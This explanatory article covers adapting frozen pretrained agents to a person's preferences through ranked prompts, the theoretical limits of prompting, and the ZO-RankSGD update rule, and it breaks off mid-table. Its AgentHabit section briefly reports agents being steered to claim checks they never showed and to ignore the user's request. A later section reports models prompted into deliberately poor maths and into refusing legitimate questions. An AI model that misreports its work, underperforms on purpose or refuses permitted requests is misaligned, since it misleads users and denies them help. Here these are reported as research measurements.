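# Adapting a frozen pretrained agent to human preferences with few ranking queries, and how far its prompt can be steered

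## What is adapted, what stays fixed and what the person is asked

Preference-based prompt adaptation fits a trained AI agent to one person's wishes without retraining it. The agent attempts a task several times, each time with a slightly different prompt. The person ranks the attempts from best to worst, and a simple procedure uses that ranking to produce the next set of prompts. A prompt here can be written instructions, a short recording of behaviour or a list of numbers. The approach belongs to the larger field of learning from human feedback, which replaces a hand-written goal with people's judgements of what a system does. Much of that field uses the judgements to change the system itself, while this approach changes only the prompt.

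Consider the "half-cheetah", a flat, two-legged simulated running robot on which researchers often test learning methods. Its user wants it to run at a certain speed. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting Decision Transformer for Few-Shot Policy Generalization*, used it in a family of 40 tasks with target speeds between 0 and 3, training their agent on 35 tasks and holding back 5 for testing. Suppose the user wants a speed of 2. A user who could give that number to an agent with a speed setting would not need rankings, but speed here stands in for things people recognise more easily than they can specify, such as an unhurried gait.

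### The frozen agent

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. In these agents, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A pretrained agent has already been trained, usually on many tasks. Fine-tuning trains it further for a new purpose, which changes the weights again. Freezing the agent keeps every weight fixed, so the only way to change what it does in a given situation is to change its input.

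One such agent is the decision transformer. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained the type of network behind language models on recorded behaviour instead of text. Each recorded attempt at a task is a trajectory, a sequence of states, actions and rewards. For each step they computed the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end. The network receives the trajectory as a repeating sequence of return-to-go, state and action, and learns to predict each action from everything before it. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this approach "return-conditioned sequence modeling".

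At run time, the operator picks a target return. The network receives the target and the first state and outputs an action. The environment then gives a reward, which the program subtracts from the target before the next step. *Prompt-Tuning Decision Transformer with Preference Ranking* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) sets the target at 1,500 in a related task that rewards the cheetah for running fast in a given direction. If the first step gave a reward of 5, the next target would be 1,495.

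The target return specifies how well the agent should perform, but doesn't always identify the task. In the speed task, the reward is a penalty for missing the target speed, so no run can score above 0. The operator therefore asks for a return of 0 whether the target speed is 1 or 2, and the agent needs other information to identify which speed is wanted.

Xu and colleagues used a trajectory prompt. They took a few steps from a demonstration of the task, each with its state, action and return-to-go, and placed them before the agent's own recent history. In the speed task, the prompt had 5 steps and the history had 20. Each step takes three units of input, so the prompt fills 15 of the 75 units. During training, the prompt and the history always came from the same task, so the network learned to treat the prompt as a clue to the history. Five steps are far too few to copy a whole run from,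 but they show how the robot was moving and what return went with it, which is enough to narrow down the speed.

The agent's performance depends heavily on its prompt. On the held-out speeds, where scores closer to 0 are better, Xu and colleagues measured −45.3 with a two-step prompt and −34.4 with a forty-step prompt. Hu and colleagues ran the same kind of agent and got −43.5 with a prompt and −146.6 without one.

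### Text, trajectories and vectors

Written text is the most familiar kind of prompt, and robots now take it too. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) tests a very simple case, putting the single word "high" in front of a robot arm's instruction to make it carry objects higher. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) at the company Physical Intelligence describe a robot model that takes a much richer prompt, which can include a task description, pictures of how the scene should look shortly, and labels for speed and quality. Each training episode was labelled with its length in time steps, rounded to the nearest 500, so an operator can later request a quick run by entering a low number.

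Users can read and write text prompts, but Ai and colleagues point out that some things are hard to put into words, such as the look of a cleanly folded t-shirt. A trajectory prompt shows the behaviour instead of describing it, so someone must already have a recording of roughly the right behaviour.

The remaining kind of prompt is the vector, or soft prompt, a list of freely adjustable numbers that enters the network where encoded words or states would otherwise go. *Hierarchical Prompt Decision Transformer* (Wang, Wang and Qi, 2024) uses learned prompts of this kind for a decision transformer, with one set of numbers for the whole task and another that varies from step to step. Soft prompts are not sharply distinct from trajectory prompts, which are also lists of numbers. Hu and colleagues search for better trajectory prompts by adding random noise to every entry, and after some rounds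 the resulting "recording" may not match anything the robot could physically have done.

### Why leave the weights alone

Sometimes the user cannot change the agent's weights because its owner keeps them private and offers the agent only as a service. *VLS* (2026), in a survey of ways to steer robot policies, mentions one that needs only black-box access, meaning that the user can send inputs and observe outputs but cannot see the policy's internals.

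Where the weights are available, the reasons to keep them frozen are the resources that retraining takes and the damage it can do. A few dozen judgements are little evidence for adjusting a whole network, while the prompt that Hu and colleagues tuned amounts to about 0.03% of the parameters. Prompts also take little storage, since a thousand users can share one network and each need only a short file. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) adds that retraining for every deployment takes fresh data and computation and undermines the point of a broadly reusable policy. Retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what the network could do before. Xu and colleagues avoid this by making no weight updates. With a frozen agent, removing the prompt restores the old behaviour exactly.

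Careful retraining can keep most skills, which weakens the last argument. In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrained robot policies on preferences between the robot's own attempts. On a real arm, the success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds. In simulation, though, their more aggressive changes reduced task success by 20% to 30%.

### Why rankings and not scores

Users could give a mark out of ten instead of a ranking, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for simulated robots. Their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to compare two clips of 1 to 2 seconds each.

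*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on a crowdworking site, each with 100 people randomly assigned either to compare items in pairs or to score each item. The researchers converted the scores into orderings and counted errors, or disagreements where no right answer existed. Comparing was faster and produced fewer errors in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, comparing had an error rate of 17% and a median time of 84 seconds, against 46% and 305 seconds for scoring. For advertising taglines the error rates were close, at 29% for comparing and 31% for scoring. So people apparently do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. But a comparison carries only one bit of information and a score can carry more, which means comparing is better only when its noise is low enough.

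A contrary result comes from *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), in which 10 adults with paralysis gave their preferences for an assistive robot's behaviour. A questionnaire took them 4 minutes 10 seconds on average. Full pairwise comparison would have needed up to 153 choices, and participants managed about 41 before the 30-minute limit, with severe fatigue. But the questionnaire asked for settings that have names, such as a low, medium or high speed. Asking directly is clearly better when the user can name the setting, which leaves rankings for cases where the user cannot.

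### The ranking oracle

*Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (Tang, Rybin and Chang, 2023) defines the person's task as that of an (m,k) ranking oracle, which receives m candidates and returns the best k in order. It doesn't order the rest, which are known only to be no better than those k. In computer science, an "oracle" is anything that answers queries, so it can be a person or a program. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, it was a program that ordered prompts by a computed score, and they list trials with real people as future work.

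Ranking the top k of m candidates implies km − k(k + 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, and a choice between two candidates is the (2,1) case. Ranking the top three of five gives 9 comparisons, and fully ordering fifteen gives 105, though the comparisons are not independent. Ranking only the top three of fifteen gives 39 and requires much less sorting than ordering them all.

That saving matters because long rankings are hard on people. According to earlier survey research cited in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017), a study of reviewing at a machine-learning conference, ordering more than a handful of statements is very demanding for respondents. In the expert study in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), participants found comparing groups of clips more flexible but more mentally demanding than comparing pairs.

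People also make mistakes, and the usual way to describe these is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each candidate A a hidden value u(A) and sets the probability that the person prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))/σ)),

where σ measures how noisy the person is. Take the user who wants speed 2, let a candidate's value be minus its distance from 2, and let σ be 0.2. Candidate A runs at 1.8 and B at 1.4, so their values are −0.2 and −0.6. The difference of 0.4, divided by 0.2, is 2, and the user picks A with probability 0.88. Now replace B by a candidate that runs at 1.75. The probability falls to 0.56, which is not much better than a coin toss. For this reason Tang and colleagues advise keeping the candidates far enough apart for a person to tell them apart.

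The formula somewhat overstates how reliable human judges are, because it implies that they almost never err when the difference is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which would lower the 0.88 to 0.84. The formula also cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Shankar and colleagues maintain that human preferences are often circular in this way.

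### Queries and rollouts

A query is one request to the oracle. A rollout is one run of the agent under one candidate prompt, and a query to a human judge needs at least one rollout for each candidate shown. Twenty rankings of 15 candidates therefore need 300 rollouts, while twenty choices between two candidates need only 40, though both count as 20 queries. A budget stated only in queries hides this difference. If each clip lasted 10 seconds, the 300 rollouts would take 50 minutes to watch, before any sorting, and the participants in Shankar and colleagues' study were worn out after 30 minutes. If the agent's behaviour varied from run to run and each prompt needed three runs to give a fair impression, the rankings would need 900 rollouts.

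The published settings leave the number of queries unclear. Hu and colleagues report 20 iterations and rankings of 15 rollouts, but they also list 10 steps per iteration for the version that runs the agent live. If each step needs its own ranking, the total is 200 queries and 3,000 rollouts.

### Reach and budget

Adaptation can fail because no prompt makes the frozen agent do what the user wants, or because a suitable prompt exists but the available rankings are too few to find it. The first limit is the agent's reach, the set of behaviours that some prompt can produce, and the second is the ranking budget. If the user wants the cheetah to run at speed 2 and the starting prompt shows a speed of 0.5, the problem is probably the budget, since the agent trained on speeds up to 3. If the user wants speed 6, the problem is probably reach. In either case the user may see a robot that still runs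 at the wrong speed after an hour of rankings, but more rankings can only fix a budget problem.

Rho and colleagues use a related idea, the effective support of a policy, which is the set of trajectories whose probability density is at least some small threshold ε. A behaviour outside this set will hardly ever appear among the candidates, so people will rarely get the chance to rank it first. Reach is wider than the effective support under any single prompt, because a run that is very rare under one prompt may be common under another. Rho and colleagues changed the weights to get past the initial support, and with 150 labelled trajectories they raised the height at which a real robot arm carried an object from 10.7 to 19.8 cm. *Steertuning Policies from a Few Human Videos* (2026) describes the same limit for a related technique that changes how a frozen policy samples its actions: steering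 alone cannot teach behaviours that the base policy does not know. Hu and colleagues remark that large changes to a prompt are hard when ranking queries are few. Their remark is about the query budget and leaves open whether a suitable prompt exists.

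## Which changes a prompt can carry

Before using ranking queries to search for a prompt, it helps to know whether a suitable one exists. That depends mostly on what the agent learned in pretraining. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. In their view, a network trained on many tasks behaves like a weighted mixture of predictors, one for each task, and a prompt changes the weights.

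### Prompting as conditioning

Let τ be a task and P(τ) its share of the pretraining data. The network reads a sequence x and predicts the next item. Training penalises it for giving a low probability to what actually came next, and the predictor with the smallest average penalty is

P(next | x) = Σ P(next | x, τ) · P(τ | x), summed over all tasks τ,

where P(τ | x) is proportional to P(x | τ) · P(τ).

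The second line is Bayes' rule. Each task's probability starts at its pretraining share and rises if the task would have made the observed sequence likely. The network need not carry out this calculation explicitly, but if it is flexible enough and trains for long enough, its predictions will nearly match the result. A prompt goes in front of the sequence, so it acts as extra observations. It can shift probability from one task to another, but it cannot raise the probability of a task whose share was zero. It also cannot change P(next | x, τ), which describes how the network behaves once the task is clear.

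Genewein and colleagues test only prediction, but they note that the theory extends to other training penalties. The decision transformer's penalty is squared error, and minimising that gives an average of the actions for each task, weighted by the task's current probability. If a trajectory prompt fits speeds 1 and 3 equally well, the cheetah's joints receive the average of two sets of forces, which may produce neither gait. A good prompt therefore has to distinguish the intended task from the others as well as roughly fit it.

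The positive result is that some prompt makes the ideal predictor nearly optimal on a single target task, provided that task has a nonzero share of pretraining. Enough data from the task itself usually works as the prompt, because probability concentrates on the task that produced the data. The exact target need not have appeared before. After pretraining on coins of every possible bias, a bias that happened not to occur does not count as new. By the same reasoning, a prompt should be able to steer the agent to the five speeds that Xu and colleagues held out, since they lie in the same range as the training speeds.

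Prompting may fail when the target is itself a mixture of tasks, even if each of those tasks was common in pretraining. It may also fail when the task is new in substance, meaning that it needs behaviour unlike that of any specialist on the panel. For large models it is hard to say what counts as new, because nobody knows exactly which tasks the training data contained.

### One coin and two coins

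Genewein and colleagues tested this on coin flips, where they could calculate the ideal predictor exactly. They trained two small networks on sequences of 100 flips: a transformer with one attention layer, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence step by step. Each sequence came from a new coin whose chance of heads was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After h heads in n flips, the ideal predictor puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (h + 1)/(n + 2).

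The first target was a single coin with a 0.2 chance of heads. A prompt of 100 flips with 20 heads would bring the ideal prediction to 21/102, or 0.206, and leave a standard deviation of about 0.04 in the estimate of the coin's bias. Six flips with one head give 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so the next few flips can still move the prediction well away from 0.2. The researchers limited most prompts to six items and tried all 64 possible sequences of six flips. Even the best sequence fell short of the optimum, which a soft prompt of six vectors reached in both networks. Most methods that changed the weights also did very well.

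For the second target, the program picked a coin with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, at equal odds, at the start of each sequence and used it for every flip. The ideal predictor starts with equal odds on the two coins and soon strongly favors one. After six heads in ten flips, the 0.8 coin is 16 times as likely as the 0.2 coin, and the chance of another head is 0.76. A predictor that allows for every possible bias assigns 0.58.

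No sequence of flips turns the second predictor into the first. The first needs a distribution over biases with two peaks and nothing in between, but the second starts from a uniform distribution, and any run of heads and tails leaves it with at most one peak. A prompt with mostly heads points to a high bias, and one with mostly tails points to a low bias. A balanced prompt points to 0.5, the only one of these conclusions that is certainly wrong.

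Soft prompts are not sequences of flips, so this argument doesn't strictly cover them. Soft prompting improved on the unprompted network but still did not reach the optimum, even when the prompt was lengthened from 6 to 25 vectors. Retraining all the weights did reach the optimum. On the transformer, LoRA (low-rank adaptation) also reached it, by leaving the original weights in place and training only a small correction to add to them.

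The impossibility depends on the pretraining mix. If a network had trained on only two coins, a balanced prompt could preserve the mixture of both. At the other extreme, an ideal universal predictor, whose mix contains every computable process, can be prompted to come close to any computable target, though the prompt may have to be very long. The problem can also be avoided outside the network. The two-coin predictor is a weighted average of two single-coin predictors, each of which a prompt can produce, so a program could run the network under both prompts and average their predictions, giving more weight to whichever had predicted better so far.

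A soft prompt brought even an untrained transformer with random weights close to the optimum on the two-coin task, though its performance fell off rapidly beyond the 50 flips used for tuning. The untrained LSTM hardly responded. Evidently soft prompts can work by exploiting a network's wiring as well as by supplying evidence about the task. Genewein and colleagues consider the limits of this effect unclear.

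These experiments measure how far a prompt can steer the agent when data is plentiful. The soft prompts came from 1,000 steps of gradient descent, using 256,000 sequences from the target task. A person ranking robot runs provides very little information by comparison, so a few dozen rankings may not be enough to find a prompt that this method finds easily.

### Tasks that no prompt fits

The Bayesian account describes an ideal predictor. Other researchers have studied the transformer itself, and some of the limits they found hold for prompts of any length.

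Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, constructed a dataset of just two examples that defeats every prompt. Each example is a pair of input vectors. The pairs differ in their first vector and share their last, x₀, and the task calls for a different output at x₀ in each pair. A transformer's attention step computes a weighted average over everything in the input. Let A₁ and A₂ be its results at x₀ for the two pairs without a prompt. Adding a prompt changes each result Aᵢ to

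λᵢ · Aᵢ + μᵢ · A_P,

where λᵢ and μᵢ are positive numbers and A_P is the prompt's own contribution. A_P depends only on the prompt and x₀, so it is the same vector in both examples. The prompt can push one result harder than the other, but it has to push both in the same direction. Wang and colleagues chose the examples so that no single direction serves for both.

The proof covers a transformer with one layer and one attention head. It assumes that the attention matrices have full rank, that the layer can produce the desired outputs, and that the vectors have enough dimensions. In a test with ten-dimensional vectors, lengthening the prompt stopped reducing the error after a certain point. Retraining the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each vector separately, reduced the error almost to zero, as did LoRA.

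The result is weaker for agents used in practice, which have many layers. If every block in the network shrinks the differences between inputs, the network can never give two different inputs the same output, so a prompt of limited size cannot make it treat two situations alike. This condition has to be checked for each pretrained network.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, dropped most of the assumptions behind the one-layer result and extended it to several attention heads. They also proved two limits, for transformers of any depth, on how much a prompt can store. Both limits assume that the prompt's vectors have bounded size, that a small change to the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple L of that change, and that outputs only have to be right to within a precision ε.

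A counting argument limits how much a prompt can store. Prompts that are close enough together give the same outputs to within ε, so only a finite number of prompts have meaningfully different outputs. For prompts of m vectors, that number is at most about a^m, where a depends on L, ε and the size of the vectors. The number of possible sets of answers to k questions grows like b^k. Once k exceeds a fixed multiple of m, there are far more sets of answers than meaningfully different prompts, so most sets have no prompt that produces them. The amount a prompt can store therefore grows at most in proportion to its length.

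The second limit applies to prompts of any length. Attention takes averages, so the effect of a very long prompt depends on the proportion of each kind of vector in it. Adding more vectors only adjusts these proportions more finely, and at a fixed precision, finer adjustments eventually stop making a difference.

The limit on how much information a prompt can carry is unlikely to hinder someone adapting an agent to a single preference, such as speed, because that takes very little information to specify. It matters more to a user who wants one prompt to hold separate instructions for thousands of situations.

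Written prompts face stricter limits, since they can only use existing words. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that for some sets of questions, no fixed transformer has a text prompt of practical length (at most polynomial in the length of the answers) for every possible set of answers. Prompts much shorter than the task rarely enable a model to succeed if it fails without one. Prompts that are much too long tend to drown out the question, so the model gives the same answer to all questions of the same length that end in the same word or symbol. Prompts whose length is proportional to that of the answers avoid both problems.

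Yu and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a suitable text prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, though particular cases may be easy. A failed search doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists.

*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) applies a similar argument to the person who writes the prompt. If people can want more things than their prompts can distinguish, at least two different wishes produce the same prompt, and the model must get one of them wrong. More training data or a larger model cannot remove that error. Rankings give a person another way to express the difference, but the text prompt the search produces still has to capture it.

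### Why some transformers can be prompted to do anything

A second group of theorems seems to contradict all this. Wang and colleagues themselves prove that there is a transformer which, with the right prompt, approximates any function in a very broad class to any chosen accuracy. (The class is the Lipschitz functions, whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in input.)

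Their transformer stores a list of functions in its weights, each with its own prompt, and applies the one that matches the prompt it receives. The list is finite because they round all inputs and outputs to points on a grid. With 4 grid points there are 4⁴, or 256, functions, and with 16 points there are 16¹⁶, or about 18 billion billion. The prompt only has to identify one function, but there are so many that this takes a prompt about as long as a full table of that function's outputs.

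In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2024), Aleksandar Petrov, Philip Torr and Adel Bibi studied prefix-tuning, which trains vectors that go in front of the input, often at every layer. According to Genewein and colleagues, they found that such methods can bring out skills a pretrained model already has, but may fail on new tasks that need new attention patterns, meaning that the model must draw on different parts of the input. But in later work they showed that quite small transformers can be universal in Wang and colleagues' sense. According to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), one attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function, and for sequences the depth required grows in proportion to their length.

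The two groups of theorems are compatible because they are about different transformers. A universality theorem shows that every function has a prompt for some transformer chosen for the proof, while a limit shows that some function has no prompt for a given transformer. Pretraining makes a network good at its training tasks, but nothing in that process ensures that every function has a prompt. Meyer and colleagues criticize the universality results in general because they rely on weights designed to suit prompting and so reveal little about pretrained models.

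They also calculated the prompt size needed for one such construction, which comes from a different Hu and colleagues (2025) than the group that tuned the cheetah's prompts. Memorising two very short input-output pairs would take a prompt of more than 10^(10^640) numbers, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) is the hardest result to fit into this picture. It uses a single attention layer with random weights, so the layer has no stored catalogue of functions, and shows that a suitable soft prompt makes it approximate any function in another broad class. The prompt holds the function and makes the layer imitate kernel regression, which predicts a value by averaging known values and counting nearby ones more. This requires some combination of a longer prompt, larger numbers in it and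 a wider network. Meyer and colleagues hold the network and the size of the numbers fixed, so the two results don't conflict. But this approach is the opposite of adapting an agent with a little feedback, because a user would have to supply the whole function through the prompt.

### How language-model agents respond

Theory can't settle whether a particular agent will follow a particular prompt, so direct trials matter. The broadest are in *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that carry out everyday tasks for a user, such as planning a trip, with web search and code execution tools. The paper derives 23 "axes" of behaviour from 408 recorded runs. Each axis is a choice that an agent makes one way or another, such as when to ask the user questions or how to handle conflicting requirements.

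For the steering test, they used two models from one family, Gemma 4 31B and the smaller Gemma 4 12B. On each axis, they found the behaviour the model showed least often, wrote one instruction asking for it, and added that instruction to the system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before the user's request). Each model then did 86 tasks once under each of the 23 instructions, with another language model playing the user. A separate model labelled the runs without seeing the instructions. In a check on 364 cases, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 83.5% of the time.

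On average, the rare behaviours rose from 3.6% to 23.0% of labels in the larger model and from 3.3% to 21.5% in the smaller. These averages hide enormous differences between the axes:

| Behaviour requested | Gemma 4 31B, before and after | Gemma 4 12B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss something other than what the user asked for | 1.9% → 100.0% | 4.4% → 98.8% |
| Use emoji or ornaments throughout | 16.5% → 98.4% | 3.2% → 96.5% |
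| Ask the user questions both before and after the first answer | 6.3% → 52.7% | 6.1% → 61.6% |
| Claim to have checked the first result, without showing the check | 2.2% → 46.5% | 1.3% → 8.9% |
| Search the web only after the first answer | 4.3% → 37.2% | 4.7% → 28.3% |
| Cite sources throughout the answer | 4.1% → 6.6% | 3.2% → 8.5% |
| Leave out whatever depends on missing information, without comment | 1.6% → 11.6% | 1.6% → 1.6% |
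| Leave the main judgement open | 2.2% → 3.1% | 1.3% → 0.4% |

The typical instruction had little effect, with a median change of 5.8 percentage points for the larger model and 8.1 for the smaller. Instructions also had side effects. Telling the model to wander off the subject changed its behaviour on the other 22 axes about five times as much as the average instruction did.

A small change in this test does not show that a prompt cannot produce the behaviour, because Song and colleagues wrote only one instruction for each axis and did not search for a better one. Some behaviours also need an opportunity to appear. An agent can restore a forgotten requirement after a reminder only if the user gives one, and many runs contained no reminder. Lack of opportunity is a weaker explanation for a small change in source citation, since most practical advice contains claims that a source could support.

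Mostly the same axes were easy to change in both models. Across the 22 axes on which both received the same instruction, the correlation between their changes was 0.909. Two axes that moved by 80 points or more in both models raised that figure considerably. When Song and colleagues compared only the order of the axes, the correlation fell to 0.694. A trial on a small model is therefore a fair guide to which changes will be very large in a larger related model, but a poorer guide to the order of the rest.

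Changing the weights, in the form they tried, did not do better. They trained the smaller Gemma on runs from Claude Opus 5, the model whose habits differed most from Gemma's. One version learned to imitate Opus's runs, and another learned from pairs in which Opus's run was marked as better than Gemma's. On a scale where 1 means identical habits, similarity to Opus went from 0.604 to 0.601 with imitation and to 0.607 with pairs. Neither change was statistically significant. Both versions stayed close to the original Gemma, with similarities of 0.908 and 0.932 respectively.

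This training was light, using LoRA and only 27 and 75 updates, so the result is consistent with the coin experiments, in which weight changes succeeded after 1,000 updates on plentiful data. Still, a prompt's failure alone is not a reason to expect a little retraining to work.

### When habits override the prompt

An agent can respond weakly to a prompt because it has a strong habit of doing the opposite. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) told language models to play a student who is bad at maths and then gave them school-level problems. Three Qwen-2.5 models still got between 88% and 94.5% right, hardly fewer than when they played a good student. Llama-3.1-8B dropped to 43% and Olmo-3.1-32B to 19%, so the strength of the habit varies widely between models.

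Their remedy is to turn up the strength of the system prompt. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. They compute the scores twice, once with the wanted system prompt (z_sys) and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant" (z_def), and choose the next word from

z_sys + α(z_sys − z_def).

With α = 0 this is ordinary prompting. Suppose the model is playing a six-year-old and someone asks for the melting point of iron. The exact figure might score 3 under the child prompt and 5 under the default, while "dunno" might score 2.5 under the child prompt and 0 under the default. The exact figure therefore scores slightly higher with ordinary prompting. With α = 1, the exact figure scores 1 and "dunno" scores 5.

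In Bayesian terms, the default prompt gives each word a starting probability, and the ratio between the two prompts' probabilities is the evidence the instruction adds. Setting α to 1 in the formula counts that evidence twice. At α = 2, the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-14B as a bad student fell from 91% to 11%. The frozen weights could evidently produce the behaviour, but the plain instruction was too weak to bring it out.

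Turning up the strength lowered the same model's accuracy as a good student from 92.5% to 75.5%. In another test, the models had to stick to one subject and refuse everything else. Setting α to 1 raised Llama's refusals of ordinary off-topic questions from 18% to 61%, but cut its acceptance of legitimate ones from 99% to 73%. Replacing the default prompt with one that described the unwanted behaviour kept acceptance at 98%, but refusals reached only 44%. The method also needs access to the model's scores, which many commercial services do not provide, and it roughly doubles the computation.

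Habit cannot fully explain why a prompt fails to make some changes. Ignoring the user's request is about as unhelpful as an assistant can be, yet the Gemma models did it almost every time they were told to.

The first prompt is often a poor one. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) tried to make agents based on Llama-3.3-70B more willing to take risks, more altruistic or more creative. Adjusting the network's internal activity often worked better than a prompt that simply described the desired character. The advantage shrank with better prompts, which included worked examples or asked the model to reason step by step.

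### Sorting the wanted change

It is worth deciding which of four kinds of change is wanted before collecting any rankings.

- Selecting: the agent already shows the behaviour in some situations or under some prompt, and the user wants that one behaviour throughout. Running at speed 2 is an example. This is the best case for a prompt, and the main question is how many rankings it takes to find one.
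- Re-weighting: the agent has several habits, and the user wants more of one and less of another, such as more questions before it starts work. A prompt can often do this, but the size of the effect is unpredictable and an exact proportion is hard to get. Trying several quite different prompts, with examples in some of them, is a sensible first step.
- Combining: the user wants the agent to keep two behaviours available and choose between them as evidence comes in, or to show together two features that never occurred together in training. A single prompt may fail here even if it can produce each behaviour separately. Two prompts and a rule for switching between them may be enough for the first kind of combination.
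- Newly learning: nothing like the behaviour appeared in pretraining, as with the cheetah whose user wants speed 6. A prompt is unlikely to supply the missing skill, and the better plan is to change the weights or choose another agent.

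## How rankings are turned into changes to the prompt

A vector or trajectory prompt is a list of d numbers, which can be treated as a point x in d-dimensional space. Adapting the prompt means choosing how much to raise or lower each number. Let f(x) be how far the agent's behaviour under x falls short of what the user wants. A program could reduce f by stepping against its gradient ∇f(x), the direction in which f rises fastest, but it can't calculate the gradient from a formula because f exists only in the user's judgement. The program has to rely on the user's rankings of a few rollouts.

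Tang and colleagues designed ZO-RankSGD (zeroth-order rank-based stochastic gradient descent), an update rule for this situation. "Zeroth-order" means the rule works without access to gradients. Hu and colleagues used it to update the cheetah's prompts.

### One round of the method

1. Draw m random vectors ξ₁ to ξₘ, each with d independent entries from a standard normal distribution.
2. Form m candidate prompts x + μξᵢ. The scale μ sets how far they lie from the current prompt.
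3. Run the agent under each candidate and ask the user to rank the best k.
4. List every pair of candidates whose order the ranking settles. For each pair, subtract the better candidate's perturbation from the worse one's, and average the results.
5. Take a step of size η against that average.

In symbols, the estimate and the update are

g = (1/|E|) · Σ (ξⱼ − ξᵢ), summed over all pairs in which i ranked above j,

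x_new = x − ηg,

where |E| is the number of pairs.

Suppose the prompt has two numbers and starts at (0, 0), with μ = 0.1. The perturbations are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so the agent runs under the prompts (0.1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0). The user ranks them from best to worst in that order, which settles three pairs:

- first over second: (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1)
- first over third: (−1, 0) − (1, 0) = (−2, 0)
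- second over third: (−1, 0) − (0, 1) = (−1, −1)

The differences add up to (−4, 0), and dividing by 3 gives g = (−4/3, 0). With η = 0.15 the new prompt is (0.2, 0), so the prompt has moved towards the winning candidate and a little past it.

A quicker way to compute the estimate is to multiply the perturbation in j-th place by 2j − m − 1 and each unranked perturbation by k, add the results, and divide by |E|. Here the multipliers are −2, 0 and 2, so the middle candidate adds nothing to the sum. The second number in the prompt may still matter. If f is approximately linear, this ranking is consistent with any direction of improvement within 45 degrees of (1, 0), and the estimate is the middle of that range.

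If the user had picked only the winner, the estimate would have been (−3/2, 1/2). The prompt would also have moved away from the second candidate, because the second and third would have counted as equally bad.

### Why the steps go downhill on average

When two candidates are compared, the estimate is ξ₁ − ξ₂ if candidate 1 is worse and ξ₂ − ξ₁ if candidate 2 is worse, so it always points from the better candidate to the worse one. Very close to x, any smooth f is approximately linear, and the worse candidate is further uphill. Subtracting the estimate therefore never moves the prompt uphill. If f is exactly linear, the estimate's component along the gradient averages 2/√π, or about 1.13.

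Curvature can upset this. If two candidates are almost level on the slope, the bend in f may decide which of them is worse. Tang and colleagues bound the damage in their Lemma 1:

∇f(x) · E[g] ≥ ‖∇f(x)‖ − C_d · μ · L.

The left-hand side measures how well the average estimate agrees with the gradient, L is an upper limit on the curvature, and C_d is a constant that depends only on the number of dimensions. If the slope is steeper than C_d · μ · L, the average step goes downhill. The slope flattens near the best prompt, so μ has to shrink for the guarantee to hold.

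A single estimate is still mostly noise. With 100 dimensions, the difference between two perturbations is about 14 units long, but its component along the gradient is only about 1.13 units. The method works because the random components perpendicular to the gradient tend to cancel over many comparisons, within a round and between rounds.

The convergence theorem adds up the steps. After T rounds, the expected value of the flattest slope met so far is at most

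(f(x₀) − f*)/(ηT) + C_d · μ · L + (ηL/2) · V,

where f* is a lower limit on f and V bounds the average squared length of g. Large steps reduce the first term and increase the last. With the best choice of η and μ, the whole bound shrinks in proportion to √(d/T), so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

Most earlier guarantees for comparison-based methods required f to be convex, or bowl-shaped. This one doesn't, but it guarantees only a flat spot, which could be a mediocre prompt that no small change improves. It also assumes that the rankings are error-free and that f is smooth. The smoothness assumption fails if, for example, a robot falls over once some number in its prompt passes a threshold.

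### How many candidates, and how much of the order

Ranking the top k of m candidates determines the order of km − k(k + 1)/2 pairs, but this number is a poor guide to how much the program learns. Picking the best of 100 orders 99 pairs. The winner is in all of them, so averaging their differences cannot remove whatever is accidental about its perturbation. Ranking all of ten candidates orders only 45 pairs, but they are spread over all ten perturbations. In the analysis by Tang and colleagues, the part of the noise that extra candidates cannot remove shrinks in proportion to 1/k. In their tests on two 100-dimensional functions, ranking all of ten candidates beat picking the best of 100.

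The size of the effect is easy to calculate in the simplest case, a straight slope in 100 dimensions and a user who makes no mistakes. The table's last column gives the share of an average step that goes in the ideal direction.

| What the user does | Rollouts | Pairs settled | Share of the step in the ideal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
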